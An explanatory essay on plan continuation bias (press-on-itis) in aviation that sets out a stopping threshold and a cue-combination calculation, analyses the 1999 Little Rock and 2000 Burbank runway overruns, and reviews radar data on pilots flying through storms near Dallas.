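# Plan Continuation Bias: Pressing On When the Evidence Says Stop

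## What plan continuation bias is and how it differs from a sound decision to go on

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with an original plan after circumstances have changed enough to require a new one. The term comes from research on airline accidents. In a typical case, a crew continues a landing in worsening weather, or from too high and too fast, when it could climb away and try again. Pilots call this press-on-itis, get-there-itis or get-home-itis. Engineers running a test and managers with a launch date also work to a plan, and they too receive cues, which are pieces of information that bear on whether the plan is still safe.

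Continuing with a plan is often the right decision, since a plan would be of little use if people dropped it at every doubtful sign. A definition of plan continuation bias therefore has to distinguish biased persistence from a reasonable decision to continue, and the published definitions differ on this point. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, define a "plan continuation error" as a decision to continue "in the face of cues that signaled changed conditions". By that definition, a crew that notices the cues, weighs them and has good reason to continue has still made the error. Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, writes of "obvious cues", but one could object that many cues look obvious only after the crash. The definition at the head of this section follows Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation (2006),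 who require that the changed circumstances actually call for a new plan. That definition is better, though it leaves open how anyone could know at the time that a new plan was needed.

### Where the idea came from

The history of plan continuation bias begins with *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. NTSB staff started with the 293 accidents that US airlines had between 1978 and 1990. They narrowed these to the 75 that the Board had investigated most fully, then to the 37 in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. They counted 302 separate errors in those 37 accidents.

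The NTSB classed 51 of the 302 errors as tactical decision errors, which occurred in 25 of the 37 accidents. The most common was failing to break off an unstable approach, a descent to land that is outside set limits for speed, descent rate, alignment or configuration at a set height. The remedy is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away to try again or fly elsewhere. Captains who were flying the aircraft made 44 of the tactical errors. Of those 44, 26 were failures to act, including 16 failures to go around.

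Judith Orasanu and Lynne Martin, of NASA's Ames Research Center, then looked for a common pattern in the accidents with tactical decision errors. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998) reports that crews had decided to "go" in a "no go" situation, usually while conditions were ambiguous or changing. Later accounts sometimes credit NASA with the whole review, but the cases and the error count came from the NTSB.

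Orasanu and Martin's 1998 paper described the pattern without naming it. Deutsch (2005), in *Reconceptualizing Expertise*, traces the name "plan continuation errors" to another paper they wrote that year with Jeannie Davison. Orasanu and colleagues instead cite a 2001 chapter by the same three people, which Martin, Davison and colleagues (1999) listed as in press in *Identifying Error Inducing Contexts in Aviation*. The name was therefore coined between 1998 and 2001. Replacing "error" with "bias" shifts attention from the single decision to the tendency behind it. Berman and Dismukes used "bias" in reporting on a NASA study of 19 later accidents, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has since adopted it. Its *CFIT and Plan Continuation Bias* (2022) warns that the bias may be a significant factor in accidents where pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

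Orasanu and colleagues classed about three quarters of the tactical decision errors as plan continuation errors. A large share was to be expected, because the NTSB's definition of tactical decision errors included failing to change course after a signal to do so and failing to heed a warning. The figure of 25 accidents out of 37 is more informative, because the NTSB's staff chose the accidents without regard to the kind of error the crew had made.

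### Four factors that keep people going

After reading accident reports, Orasanu and Martin hypothesized that four factors might contribute to these decisions. An everyday case shows how they work. A woman is driving over a mountain pass to a family dinner when it begins to snow.

Her cues are ambiguous. The snow is light, and the road has been white before. An oncoming car has a thick layer of snow on its roof, but it may have been parked outdoors all night. Conditions worsen gradually, with no clear moment when the drive becomes unsafe. Orasanu and Martin observe that flight crews are normally in a "go" frame of mind and need a good deal of evidence to abandon a plan they are already carrying out. They also note that anyone who turns back has to justify the loss, to themselves or to an employer, which is harder when the signs are unclear. Both observations apply to drivers too.

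She may also underestimate the risk because she has crossed the pass safely in snow ten times. The psychologist James Reason called this reliance on past luck "frequency gambling". It usually works, which is why people keep doing it. Someone who has had only good crossings also has no clear idea of what the start of a bad one looks like. Orasanu and Martin ask whether the prospect of a loss plays a part too. Laboratory studies have found that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so if turning back feels like a loss, the driver may be more willing to gamble than she would otherwise be. Orasanu and Martin could not settle this question from their accident reports.

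She wants to be safe, but she also wants to get to dinner, where people are waiting. For airline pilots, the competing goals are punctuality, saving fuel and what other pilots will think. The benefit of arriving on time is certain, while the harm is only possible. Orasanu and Martin suggest that organisational and social goals often seem to take priority over safety when conditions are ambiguous.

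The last factor is that she doesn't think through the consequences. Past the last village there is nowhere to turn round and no phone signal, and it will be dark in half an hour. She would see the danger if she stopped to imagine the car stuck, but a driver peering through a windscreen has little attention to spare. According to Orasanu and Martin, stress makes this worse because people under stress consider fewer possibilities and fall back on whatever response they know best.

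It is hard to say how much each factor contributes. Orasanu and colleagues later highlighted one major hypothesis, that pilots underestimate the risk, especially when the cues are ambiguous. They noted that pilots might equally be overestimating their ability to cope.

### Related biases

Several better-known biases can produce the same behaviour, and writers often run them together.

The closest related bias is the sunk cost effect, which is treating what one has already spent and cannot recover as a reason to go on. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) illustrates it with an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which two people hold tickets for an event they would now rather skip. One paid for the ticket and the other got it free. They face the same choice, since the money is gone either way, yet most readers feel that the person who paid has more reason to go. Similarly, if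 the driver would turn back had she reached the same point without spending two hours on the road, the sunk cost effect is what keeps her going. But plan continuation bias can also occur when nobody has spent much. Orasanu and colleagues found plan continuation errors mostly during approach and landing, and occasionally before the flight had left the ground, when a crew has very little invested. A driver who never notices that the weather has changed also continues her plan, but not because of what she has already spent.

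Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Researchers study it mainly in organisations, where a manager might keep funding a product that is losing money. The manager usually knows that things are going badly and responds by adding resources, whereas a crew on a bad approach often believes it will work and adds nothing. Usage varies, and *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* gives "irrational escalation" as another name for the sunk cost fallacy. It seems more useful to keep the two apart, treating escalation as a behaviour and sunk cost as one of its possible motives, along with others such as pride.

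Confirmation bias and expectation bias are about evidence. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* reports an experiment on epidemic response in which 17 participants decided how to allocate resources and could then ask for more data. On average they picked 2.94 datasets that supported their decision and 1.82 that went against it, even though the information behind the decision had been skewed. The sample was very small, but the order of events matters because the selective search came after the decision.

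Expectation bias is more passive. Someone who expects one situation is less likely to notice signs of a different one. The driver shows confirmation bias if she asks a man at the petrol station, "It's been clear all week, hasn't it?", and expectation bias if she fails to notice that no car has come the other way for twenty minutes. Either can contribute to plan continuation bias by keeping her estimate of the danger low, but a person can also have both without having a plan.

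Plan continuation bias can also occur when people judge the situation correctly. Orasanu and Martin divide decision errors into those where people misjudge the situation and those where they judge it correctly but choose the wrong course. A driver who says "this is really dangerous" and keeps going makes the second kind of error.

### When going on is the right decision

A test for a sound decision needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that going on ends in disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping, meaning what one loses for certain by abandoning the plan: time, money, perhaps reputation. Going on costs *p* × *L* on average and stopping costs *C*. So the rule is to stop when

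*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the stopping threshold. If stopping costs a tenth as much as the disaster would, the threshold is 10%. A go-around takes some minutes and some fuel, while a crash kills people and destroys an aircraft, so the threshold for a landing is a tiny fraction of 1%. A crew can therefore be nearly sure that the landing will work and still be wrong to continue.

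Stopping has its own dangers (the driver has to turn round on a narrow road), so *p* should be the extra danger of going on compared with stopping. The rule applies as stated at the last point where stopping is possible. Before that, going a little further may be sensible because it has little downside and may bring another cue, provided that stopping will still be possible.

Berman and Dismukes describe a general human tendency to risk a very unlikely disaster to avoid a small but certain loss, such as the delay and expense of a go-around. This can be reasonable, and people do it whenever they cross a road. It becomes a mistake when the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause (*p* × *L*) is larger than the certain loss (*C*).

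The rule also shows how the importance of a goal should affect the decision. Rosser contrasts a flight to get lunch with a flight carrying a human organ for transplant. The pilot with the organ will feel far more compelled to continue, and this is partly justified, because if the patient may die without it, *C* is much larger and the threshold rises. The error would be to let the patient's need change *p*, since a storm is equally dangerous with or without a kidney on board. Someone who accepts more risk because the purpose is important, and also believes the risk is smaller for the same reason, has counted the purpose twice. This double counting is probably the clearest difference between a biased decision and a bold one, though it is hard for an observer to tell whether someone has done it.

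Money already spent doesn't affect whether finishing a project is better than stopping. Suppose a firm has spent *K* on a project, must spend a further *R* to finish it, and will then own something worth *V*. If it finishes, it ends up with *V* − *R* − *K*, and if it stops, −*K*. Since *K* is subtracted in both cases, finishing is better whenever *V* is greater than *R*.

The work that remains does count, however, and near the end there is little of it. Suppose two firms have projects that will each be worth 50 when complete. One has spent 90 and has 10 left to spend; the other has spent 10 and has 60 left. The first firm should finish, because it would spend 10 to get something worth 50, and the second should stop, because it would spend 60. The first firm would be right to finish even if it had inherited the project for nothing, so it isn't throwing good money after bad, though an observer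 might think it was. If finishing also carries a risk of disaster, the first firm should still go on as long as the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is below 40.

The sunk cost effect is hard to diagnose because in most projects the amount spent rises as the amount remaining falls. A person who grows more determined towards the end might be giving weight to what has already been spent, which is a mistake, or correctly judging that little remains to be done. Being close to the end can also be a misleading reason to continue, because the little work that remains may be dangerous. The last few hundred feet of a landing are a small part of the journey but may contain nearly all of its risk.

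Persistence alone, then, is weak evidence of bias, and formal work supports this. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models someone who must choose repeatedly between a risky option and a prudent one without knowing how likely the bad outcome is. The best policy switches at most once, from taking the risk and learning from it to permanent prudence. This would look like status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, although the person is maximising expected utility throughout. Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie make a related case in *Psychological Review*. According to a summary by the business school IESE, people with incomplete preferences may rationally stick to a choice because doing so keeps them consistent and gives them some stability.

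People sometimes continue for longer than they should. *Prospection, Perseverance, and Insight in Sequential Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants searched through a series of options for a better one, and the researchers could calculate how long it was worth continuing. Participants went on longer than that, and the more often they had already searched, the more likely they were to search again. The researchers could detect this excess because they could calculate when participants should stop, but drivers and pilots have no such figure available.

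### Three cues, counted singly and together

Most cues reach people one at a time. Berman and Dismukes stress that crews receive information in incomplete fragments spread over minutes, that each fragment fades quickly from memory, and that fitting the fragments together is hard while flying. A small calculation shows how much this can impair judgment even if a person reads each fragment correctly.

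Suppose the danger on the pass is a night stuck in the car, which the driver considers ten times as bad as missing dinner. Her threshold for turning back is therefore a 10% chance of getting stuck. When she sets out, the chance is 1%. She then sees three cues: snow on an oncoming car, a thermometer reading below freezing, and an empty road. Each is three times as likely if the pass is dangerous as if it is not.

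Such cues are easiest to combine using odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each cue multiplies the odds by 3, its likelihood ratio. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability.

| Cues counted | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |

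If the driver takes each cue separately, she raises her estimate of the danger from 1% to about 3%, which is well under 10%, and drives on. She does this for all three cues, each time without counting the earlier ones, and her arithmetic is correct each time. Counted together, the cues put the danger at about 21%, more than double the threshold, and she should turn back. Two cues together would still fall below the threshold, so her decision depends on whether she remembers the first two when the third arrives.

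This calculation assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that whether the pass is dangerous or safe, seeing one cue makes the others neither more nor less likely. Often that is false. If three people at the petrol station warn her about the pass, and all three heard it on the same radio bulletin, she has one cue and the probability of danger is still about 3%. Partly overlapping cues fall in between. If each cue after the first is only 1.5 times as likely when the pass is dangerous as when it is safe, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, the probability of danger is 6.4%, and going on is the right decision. If the harmless explanation of one cue makes the others harder to explain, the combined ratio is more than 27.

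In this example the evidence has to multiply the odds by more than 11 to justify stopping, because odds of 11 to 99 are a probability of exactly 10%. Two reasonable people who agree on every cue can therefore disagree about stopping if only one of them thinks the cues share a source. Someone who lists the crew's warnings after an accident can also overestimate the evidence for stopping, since a long list may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

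### What a bad outcome proves

When the danger is 21%, a driver who wrongly continues will still arrive safely about four times in five, and she will probably conclude that she judged it well. Berman and Dismukes suspect that pilots who repeatedly bend procedures and land safely similarly come to accept larger risks without noticing.

A sound decision can also end in disaster. Suppose that, with the same 10% threshold, 10,000 drivers face a 1% chance of getting stuck, 100 drivers face a 21% chance, and all of them go on. About 100 of the first group and 21 of the second get stuck, so about five in six of the stranded drivers had decided correctly. These figures are invented and the real proportions in any field are unknown, but sound risks can produce most of the accidents wherever they are much more common than unsound ones.

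Orasanu and Martin note that the outcome of a decision is a poor guide to its quality, because safeguards can prevent harm from a poor decision and events can overwhelm a good one. One aircraft may land safely through windshear, a sudden change in the wind, while the next may not. Calling a decision an error because of how it turned out is hindsight bias, which means judging it by an outcome its makers could not have known. *Perspectives on Human Error* similarly describes how, after a failure in aviation, medicine or industry, people commonly blame the erratic performance of whoever was working closest to it and suppose that the rest of the system was sound.

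One common safeguard is to ask what other competent people would have done with the same information. Berman and Dismukes concluded from the accidents they studied that almost all experienced pilots, knowing only what the crews knew at each moment, would be vulnerable to similar errors. That is a good reason not to treat the crews as unusually careless, but their decisions could still be unsound, because nearly all pilots may share the same bias. Judging soundness means going back to the threshold and asking which cues had arrived by the time the crew had to decide, how much those cues overlapped, and what the consequences of stopping would have been.

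Accident records don't show how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances and came to no harm. Orasanu and Martin acknowledged this limit in a footnote. They suggested looking for the same cues and reasoning in reports of flights that did not end in an accident. The NTSB also cautioned that its 37 accidents were not necessarily representative of all flights.

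## Two airliner landings: Little Rock in 1999 and Burbank in 2000

In their article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes illustrate plan continuation bias with two landings nine months apart. In each, an experienced crew continued an approach it could have abandoned, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The cockpit recordings survived, so we can examine what the pilots knew at each point and what they would have lost by stopping.

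### Little Rock, 1 June 1999

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at 10:40 pm, more than two hours late, with 145 people on board. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001) reconstructs the flight. The captain, who was flying, was a chief pilot with more than 10,000 hours. The first officer had about 4,300 hours, but the airline had hired him that January and he was still on probation.

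The pilots knew before takeoff that severe thunderstorms were forecast along the route, because their paperwork warned of them and named two alternate airports, Nashville and Dallas/Fort Worth. At 10:54 the airline's dispatcher suggested that they hurry to get in ahead of the storms, so almost from the start the plan depended on arriving before them. At 11:25 the captain said "we got to get over there quick", and a few seconds later the first officer saw lightning and said he didn't like it.

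The crew could have safely stopped at this stage, since the aircraft had enough fuel to hold until the storm passed, divert or go around. But the airline limited pilots to 14 hours on duty, so a diversion would probably have left the passengers in another city for the night. FlightGlobal, an aviation trade publication, reported that after nearly 13.5 hours on duty the pilots were hoping not to divert. The first officer told investigators that the two pilots never discussed it.

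At 11:34 the controller at Little Rock reported a thunderstorm northwest of the airport, moving through the area, with wind gusting to 44 knots. The pilots could see the storm, judged it to be about 15 miles from the airport and thought they had time. The NTSB accepted that they could reasonably have believed this. They also discussed the airline's limit on crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. The captain said it was 20 knots on a wet runway and the first officer thought 25, but when the first officer took out the manual, the captain signalled him to put it away. The captain was right about the 20 knots, but neither pilot mentioned that the limit fell to 15 knots when visibility along the runway dropped below 4,000 feet, and to 10 knots below 1,800 feet.

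At 11:39 the controller gave a windshear alert. The wind had shifted and would now be behind the aircraft on the planned runway, so the crew asked to land in the opposite direction, on runway 4R. The request was sensible, but it meant turning away from the airport and coming round again. The aircraft's weather radar covers only the area ahead, and for about seven minutes the crew could not tell exactly where the storm was relative to the airport. Breaking off the approach would still have caused only a delay.

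The crew tried to save time instead. At 11:42 the first officer suggested a short approach, and the controller then offered a visual one, flown by sight. The captain couldn't find the runway and relied on the first officer to point him towards it. Two minutes later a cloud hid the airport, and they switched to an instrument approach, which follows radio beams to the runway. Getting into position for it took them closer to the storm. They accepted another tight turn, which left less time for landing tasks. At 11:46 the controller reported heavy rain at the airport and visibility of less than a mile, and the captain said, "aw, we're goin' right into this".

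The table compares the winds the controller reported with the airline's limit. The crosswind figures are based on the steady wind, without gusts, and an assumed runway heading of 040°. The 11:47:08 figure matches the NTSB's calculation.

| Time (pm) | Wind reported, in knots | Crosswind on runway 4R | Airline's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:42:27 | from 340° at 16, gusting to 34 | 14 | 20 |
| 11:43:59 | from 330° at 21 | 20 | 20 |
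| 11:47:08 | from 350° at 30, gusting to 45 | 23 | 15 |
| 11:47:53 | from 350° at 32, gusting to 45 | 25 | 15 |
| about 11:48:30 | from 340° at 31 | 27 | 10 |
| 11:49:10 | from 330° at 28 | 26 | 10 |
| 11:49:53 | from 320° at 23 | 23 | 10 |

The table shows that the approach was outside the limits from 11:47 onward. But the pilots received this information piece by piece over the radio while flying, and they misunderstood one piece of it. The first officer read back the 11:47:08 wind as 030° instead of 350°, and the controller didn't correct him. A wind from 030° blows almost straight down runway 4R, with a crosswind of less than 10 knots, so the crew had some reason to think they were within limits.

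That reason no longer applied 45 seconds later, when a second windshear alert again reported wind from 350°. The captain responded by adding 20 knots to the approach speed. The NTSB concluded that the crew should have recognised at this alert that the approach could not continue.

Shortly afterwards, visibility along the runway fell to 1,600 feet, below the 2,400-foot minimum for this approach. But federal rules allowed a crew already on final approach to continue down to 200 feet and look for the runway, and the captain remarked that they were "established on the final". The first officer later said that he could see the runway throughout the final approach and that the reported visibility didn't match what he saw. Seeing the runway was a real cue to continue, and it is easy to leave out of a list of warnings drawn up after a crash.

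At 11:49 the captain called the situation "a can of worms". At about 400 feet the aircraft drifted to the right. The first officer remembered saying "go around", but quietly, and the recorder picked up only something unintelligible. Near 200 feet the captain lost sight of the runway for about three seconds. Dismukes (2009) points out in *Human Error or System Error* that a go-around would also have taken place in the middle of the thunderstorm. It may still have been less dangerous than landing, because the prescribed path led east and the worst of the storm lay to the northwest. Until about 11:46 the crew could have abandoned the approach with less risk, but they had let those opportunities pass.

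The aircraft touched down at 11:50:20 at 160 knots. The crew had not finished the landing checklist and had forgotten to arm the spoilers, wing panels that rise after landing and press the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes can grip. The spoilers stayed flat. The aircraft slid left and right, ran off the end of the runway at 97 knots and hit a structure that held approach lights. The captain and ten passengers died.

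In a statement in Breaking Travel News' *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, the airline cited the Board's finding that the spoilers were the most important factor in the failure to stop on the runway. With the spoilers up, the aircraft might well have stopped in time and the flight would have drawn little attention, but the decision to continue would have been no better. Less than three minutes after the landing, radar showed a microburst, a violent downdraught, over the runway, with gusts of up to 76 knots.

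### Burbank, 5 March 2000

Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, a Boeing 737 from Las Vegas with 142 people on board, was also more than two hours late. There was no storm at Burbank, California, and the crew could see the runway. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Brief* (2002), the difficulty began with air traffic control. At 6:04 pm a controller fitting the flight between two others told the crew to fly at 230 knots or faster. He then turned them towards the runway so that they joined the final approach about 8 miles out. In a later two-day sample, most aircraft arriving from the north joined it between 9 and 15 miles out.

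At 6:08 the controller cleared the crew for the approach, which automatically cancelled the speed instruction, though he didn't tell them. More than a minute passed before they put out flaps or speed brakes to slow down. They could have asked earlier for permission to slow down with one radio call.

The 737 began its final descent about three miles from the runway, on a slope of about 7° instead of the normal 3°. The first officer had told the captain that the target speed was 138 knots, and the captain had seen a 20-knot tailwind on his display. Berman and Dismukes write that at 1,000 feet the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and was descending at over three times the desired rate.

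Southwest's manual required a crew to go around if the aircraft was not "in the slot", meaning at the proper speed, descent rate and alignment. The captain knew the rule and explained it to investigators afterwards. Going around would have had little downside, so even a small risk of an accident was reason to abandon the landing, and no sensible estimate of the danger could have been low enough to justify continuing.

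For the last 35 seconds a ground-proximity warning sounded in the cockpit, first "sink rate" and then "pull up". The captain called for full flap, acknowledged that it wouldn't extend at that speed and said "it's all right". The first officer pointed at the airspeed indicator but didn't speak. The manual let pilots treat such warnings as cautions in daylight if they could see that there was no hazard, but the NTSB thought prudent pilots would still have checked their speed and descent rate.

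The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, 2,150 feet down a wet 6,032-foot runway. At that speed it needed about 4,700 feet to stop, even with the hardest braking, but less than 3,900 feet remained. It went through a blast fence at 32 knots and stopped on a city street near a petrol station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

The Burbank captain survived, unlike the captain at Little Rock. He told investigators that he had become "fixated on the runway" and couldn't explain why he hadn't gone around. He remembered the "sink rate" warning but not "pull up", although he can be heard on the recording saying "that's all right" a few seconds after that second warning. The first officer said in one account that he had thought the approach was stabilised, and in another that it had looked "out of the slot" but the captain seemed to be correcting it. Recollections like these are weak evidence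 of what either man thought at the time, but the captain's failure to remember "pull up" fits the idea that he was no longer taking warnings in.

### Why neither crew stopped

Berman and Dismukes attribute plan continuation bias to the combined effect of social and organisational influences, the limits of human cognition, and incomplete or ambiguous information.

If an airline's rule reads like strong advice, pilots may give too much weight to the schedule without noticing, and each uneventful landing after breaking the rule makes breaking it seem normal. This fits Little Rock well, because American's manual told pilots to call out deviations from the approach path but left the captain to decide how large a deviation required a go-around. The NTSB could not determine whether the approach counted as unstabilised under the company's procedures.

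It fits Burbank less well, because Southwest's manual did say that a go-around "must begin". But practice may have been looser than the manual. The manual listed landing gear down and final flaps for 1,000 feet, but both the captain and the airline's vice-president of operations told investigators that flaps at 5° were enough. Flight 1455 was too fast even by the looser standard.

There were also social influences inside the cockpit. By at least one of his own accounts, each first officer had doubts, but neither put them clearly to the captain. The Little Rock first officer testified that flying with a chief pilot had not affected how he behaved. He may be right, but he was on probation and might not have noticed such an effect, and one accident can't settle the question.

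Expectation bias may have made the Little Rock crew slower to see that the storm had arrived. Limited memory may also have played a part. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in the first windshear alert (three sets of place, direction and speed) and gives the average limit of working memory as seven. This explains why the crew might not have remembered the details, but it explains their decision less well, because they had understood that the wind had shifted and had asked for another runway. Dismukes's better observation is that, when considering the winds, the crew discussed whether it was legal to land but never whether to continue the approach.

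The crew of Flight 1420 had lost their radar picture for seven minutes, and even a good picture would not have shown the winds spreading out from the storm. At Burbank the instruments showed the speed and height, but no cockpit display calculated whether an aircraft that high and fast could still stop on the runway, so the pilots had to judge that themselves. They had a computer that calculated landing distances, which the airline told them to use for short runways, heavy aircraft and tailwinds. They didn't use it, although all three conditions applied.

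Incomplete information differs from the other two causes because it makes mistakes more likely without making the reasoning worse. Even an unbiased crew would sometimes continue into a storm if the radar was pointing the wrong way. Of the three causes, this one counts most in the crews' favour. It seems to largely explain the Little Rock crew's decisions before 11:46. By the time the captain said they were going right into the storm, he understood the situation, so his decision to continue needs another explanation.

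Berman and Dismukes also describe "snowballing workload," in which work builds on itself faster and faster. Continuing a poor approach creates tasks that a normal one doesn't have, such as losing height and speed quickly or finding the runway through rain. These tasks take up the pilots' attention, and the pressure causes stress, which narrows attention further and reduces working memory. Busy pilots start reacting to each event as it comes and stop asking whether the approach will work. They then continue by default, which brings more work. Dismukes calls this a catch-22, because people are least able to think ahead when they most need to.

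On Flight 1420, the captain forgot to call for landing flaps until the first officer asked about them, and after that neither pilot armed the spoilers. The two probable causes that the NTSB named, continuing the approach and failing to check the spoilers, were probably connected, because continuing took up the attention the pilots needed to notice the mistake.

Fatigue is an alternative explanation for some of this. The Little Rock captain had been awake for more than 16 hours and was well past his usual bedtime. A sleep researcher told investigators that tired people tend to keep trying one solution after it has stopped working, which closely resembles plan continuation bias. But the Burbank pilots had slept normally, by their own accounts, and crashed at about 6:10 p.m. Fatigue may have made things worse at Little Rock, but it can't account for both flights.

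### What the accident samples can show

The two flights come from a larger NASA study, *The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006), which reviewed the NTSB's reports on the 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that the Board had attributed mainly to crew error. Berman and Dismukes report that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine. A more common pattern, found in 12 of the 19, was that the crew had only seconds to respond to something unexpected, such as a false stall warning just after take-off, which has little to do with a tendency to stick to a plan. Berman and Dismukes's article gives no rule for deciding when the bias was "apparent", so the count of nine depends on the judgment of researchers who knew how each flight had ended.

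Berman and Dismukes also cite a Flight Safety Foundation task force that found press-on-itis in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. The title of its published results refers to approach-and-landing accidents and to accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. Berman and Dismukes give neither the number of cases nor the task force's definition of press-on-itis, and say only that plan continuation bias "appears to underlie" it. A review of landing accidents is also likely to find a lot of pressing on, because the usual alternative to a bad landing is to break it off. The 42% is close to the nine out of 19 (47%), but the two figures measure different things.

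Both samples, like the NTSB's earlier 37 accidents, leave out the crews who pressed on and landed safely, and the danger of pressing on depends on how many of those there were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 million landings and 19 accidents, and that the crew pressed on in nine of the 19. If crews press on in 1% of all landings, that is 100,000 landings with nine accidents, or about one in 11,000. The other 9.9 million have ten accidents, or about one in a million. Pressing on is then about 90 times as dangerous, though more than 99.99% of the crews who do it still land without an accident. If crews press on in half of all landings, the two groups have almost the same accident rate and pressing on adds no danger, yet the accident reports would look the same as in the first case.

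### Would almost any crew have done the same?

Berman and Dismukes claim that almost all experienced pilots would have been vulnerable to similar errors, but the strength of that claim depends on what "vulnerable" means. If it means only that any pilot might have done the same on a bad night, the claim is almost certainly true but not very informative. They offer some evidence for the stronger claim that most pilots would have done the same.

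Dismukes cites a radar study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which airliners commonly flew through thunderstorms while approaching to land. He also reports that in about 1% of 16,000 airline approaches, the crew arrived too high or too fast and landed from an unstabilised approach. That is about 160 landings roughly like the one at Burbank, and he mentions no accident among them. On ordinary flights, crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, which also suggests the two captains were not unusual.

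The NTSB was more cautious. It wrote that just before Flight 1420's final approach, some crews might have continued while others would have held or diverted, and that some would have abandoned the approach in its last minutes. It gave no numbers either. At Burbank, Flight 1455 descended on a slope of 7°, while most of the 70 landings that NTSB investigators compared it with were on a slope of between 3° and 4°. Its approach was therefore unusual, but the comparison is weak evidence of how other crews would have behaved in the same situation, because few of them had a controller who left them, in the NTSB's words, no "safe options other than a go-around maneuver".

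The figure of 160 landings is incomplete in a similar way, because it counts only crews who landed. To judge the claim, we would also need to know how many crews arrived just as high and fast but went around. Nearly all crews press on if that number is 20, but very few do if it is 2,000.

The study's framing also made the claim hard to refute. For each accident, Dismukes and colleagues asked why any crew in that position might be vulnerable, not whether most would be. A thoughtful expert can nearly always find a reason why a crew might be vulnerable. The researchers acknowledged that there was little data on how typical the accident crews' actions were.

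The claim is more convincing for Little Rock than for Burbank. Until about 11:46 the crew of Flight 1420 were doing what airline crews commonly did near thunderstorms, with a radar picture that was missing for reasons outside their control. The crew of Flight 1455 had a written rule, a clear view, an easy alternative and a warning sounding in the cockpit. Other pilots might well have continued too, since 160 crews in the flight data did something similar. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to put many crews in the same position and count how many continue.

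## Pilots on ordinary flights and in simulators: how often they press on, and why

Accident reports leave out the crews who pressed on and landed safely. Radar records of aircraft arriving in thunderstorms, and airlines' flight data on unstable approaches, include some of these crews. In both, pilots near the runway continued far more often than they stopped. It is harder to tell how many of them were wrong to continue.

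### Flying through storms near Dallas

In the 1990s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory wanted to help controllers predict which routes pilots would refuse in a storm. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) measured what pilots did on nine stormy days in the spring and summer of 1997. During the 63 hours they studied, about 4,300 aircraft came in to land at Dallas-Fort Worth or Dallas Love Field.

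Radar gave each aircraft's position every five seconds, and other radars measured the rain on a scale from 1 to 6. A computer program picked out aircraft that flew into rain of about level 2 or above. Software couldn't reliably recognise a detour, so an analyst watched animated replays and marked the aircraft that turned to avoid a storm. Rhoda and Pawlak counted 1,952 encounters involving 1,279 aircraft. Pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 encounters, about two thirds, and around it in 642.

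The two-thirds figure includes many encounters with light rain. Controllers' usual rule of thumb was that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or higher, which Rhoda and Pawlak called heavy weather. The table separates light rain from heavy, and its figures for light rain are the total encounters minus the heavy ones.

| Encounter | Number | Pilot flew through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain, any distance | 1,044 | 887 | 85% |
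| Heavy weather, more than 25 km from the airport | 611 | 157 | 26% |
| Heavy weather, within 25 km of the airport | 297 | 266 | 90% |

Far from the airport, pilots mostly followed the rule of thumb. Near it, they flew through nearly everything, including level 4 and 5 storms, and none of the weather measurements helped predict which pilots would turn away. Only 31 did so in heavy weather, which left little data to learn from. There were 423 encounters with heavy weather among the 4,300 arriving aircraft, so at most one in ten flew through it.

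The closer the pilots were to finishing their flights, the less the weather affected what they did, which is what we would expect from plan continuation bias. But Rhoda and Pawlak wrote that they couldn't know the reasons without talking to the pilots, and they listed several things that change near an airport.

Some of these changes make turning away more disruptive. Aircraft close to the runway are flying in a sequence and have little room to turn without losing their place. Those that turned away within 25 km flew much longer paths on average than those that went straight on, while turning away farther out added almost no distance. Other changes make the danger harder to judge. The crew is busier and has less time to look outside, the aircraft's radar picks up more clutter from the ground, and the aircraft may be flying below the most intense part of the storm.

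Pilots near the airport also get information they don't have farther out. They share a radio frequency with the crews ahead of them and hear about rough rides and abandoned landings. At many airports, controllers must pass on windshear alerts. A crew that has heard no complaints and no alert has some reason to continue.

A higher cost of stopping raises the threshold *C* / *L* from the first section, but probably not by enough to explain a jump from 26% to 90%. A threshold that starts as a tiny fraction of 1% is still tiny after a tenfold rise. Windshear is also more dangerous near the ground, where a crew has less height to recover. The pilots' lack of information seems a better defence than the inconvenience of a detour.

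Stopping too late can be more dangerous than pressing on. On several occasions at Dallas, severe weather covered the paths that aircraft follow after an abandoned landing while the airport was still using its runways. When the first crew abandoned its landing, several aircraft turned sharply and flew into very heavy rain, windshear and even microbursts. Pressing on may have been the better option for those crews by then, and any mistake would have come earlier, as it probably did at Little Rock.

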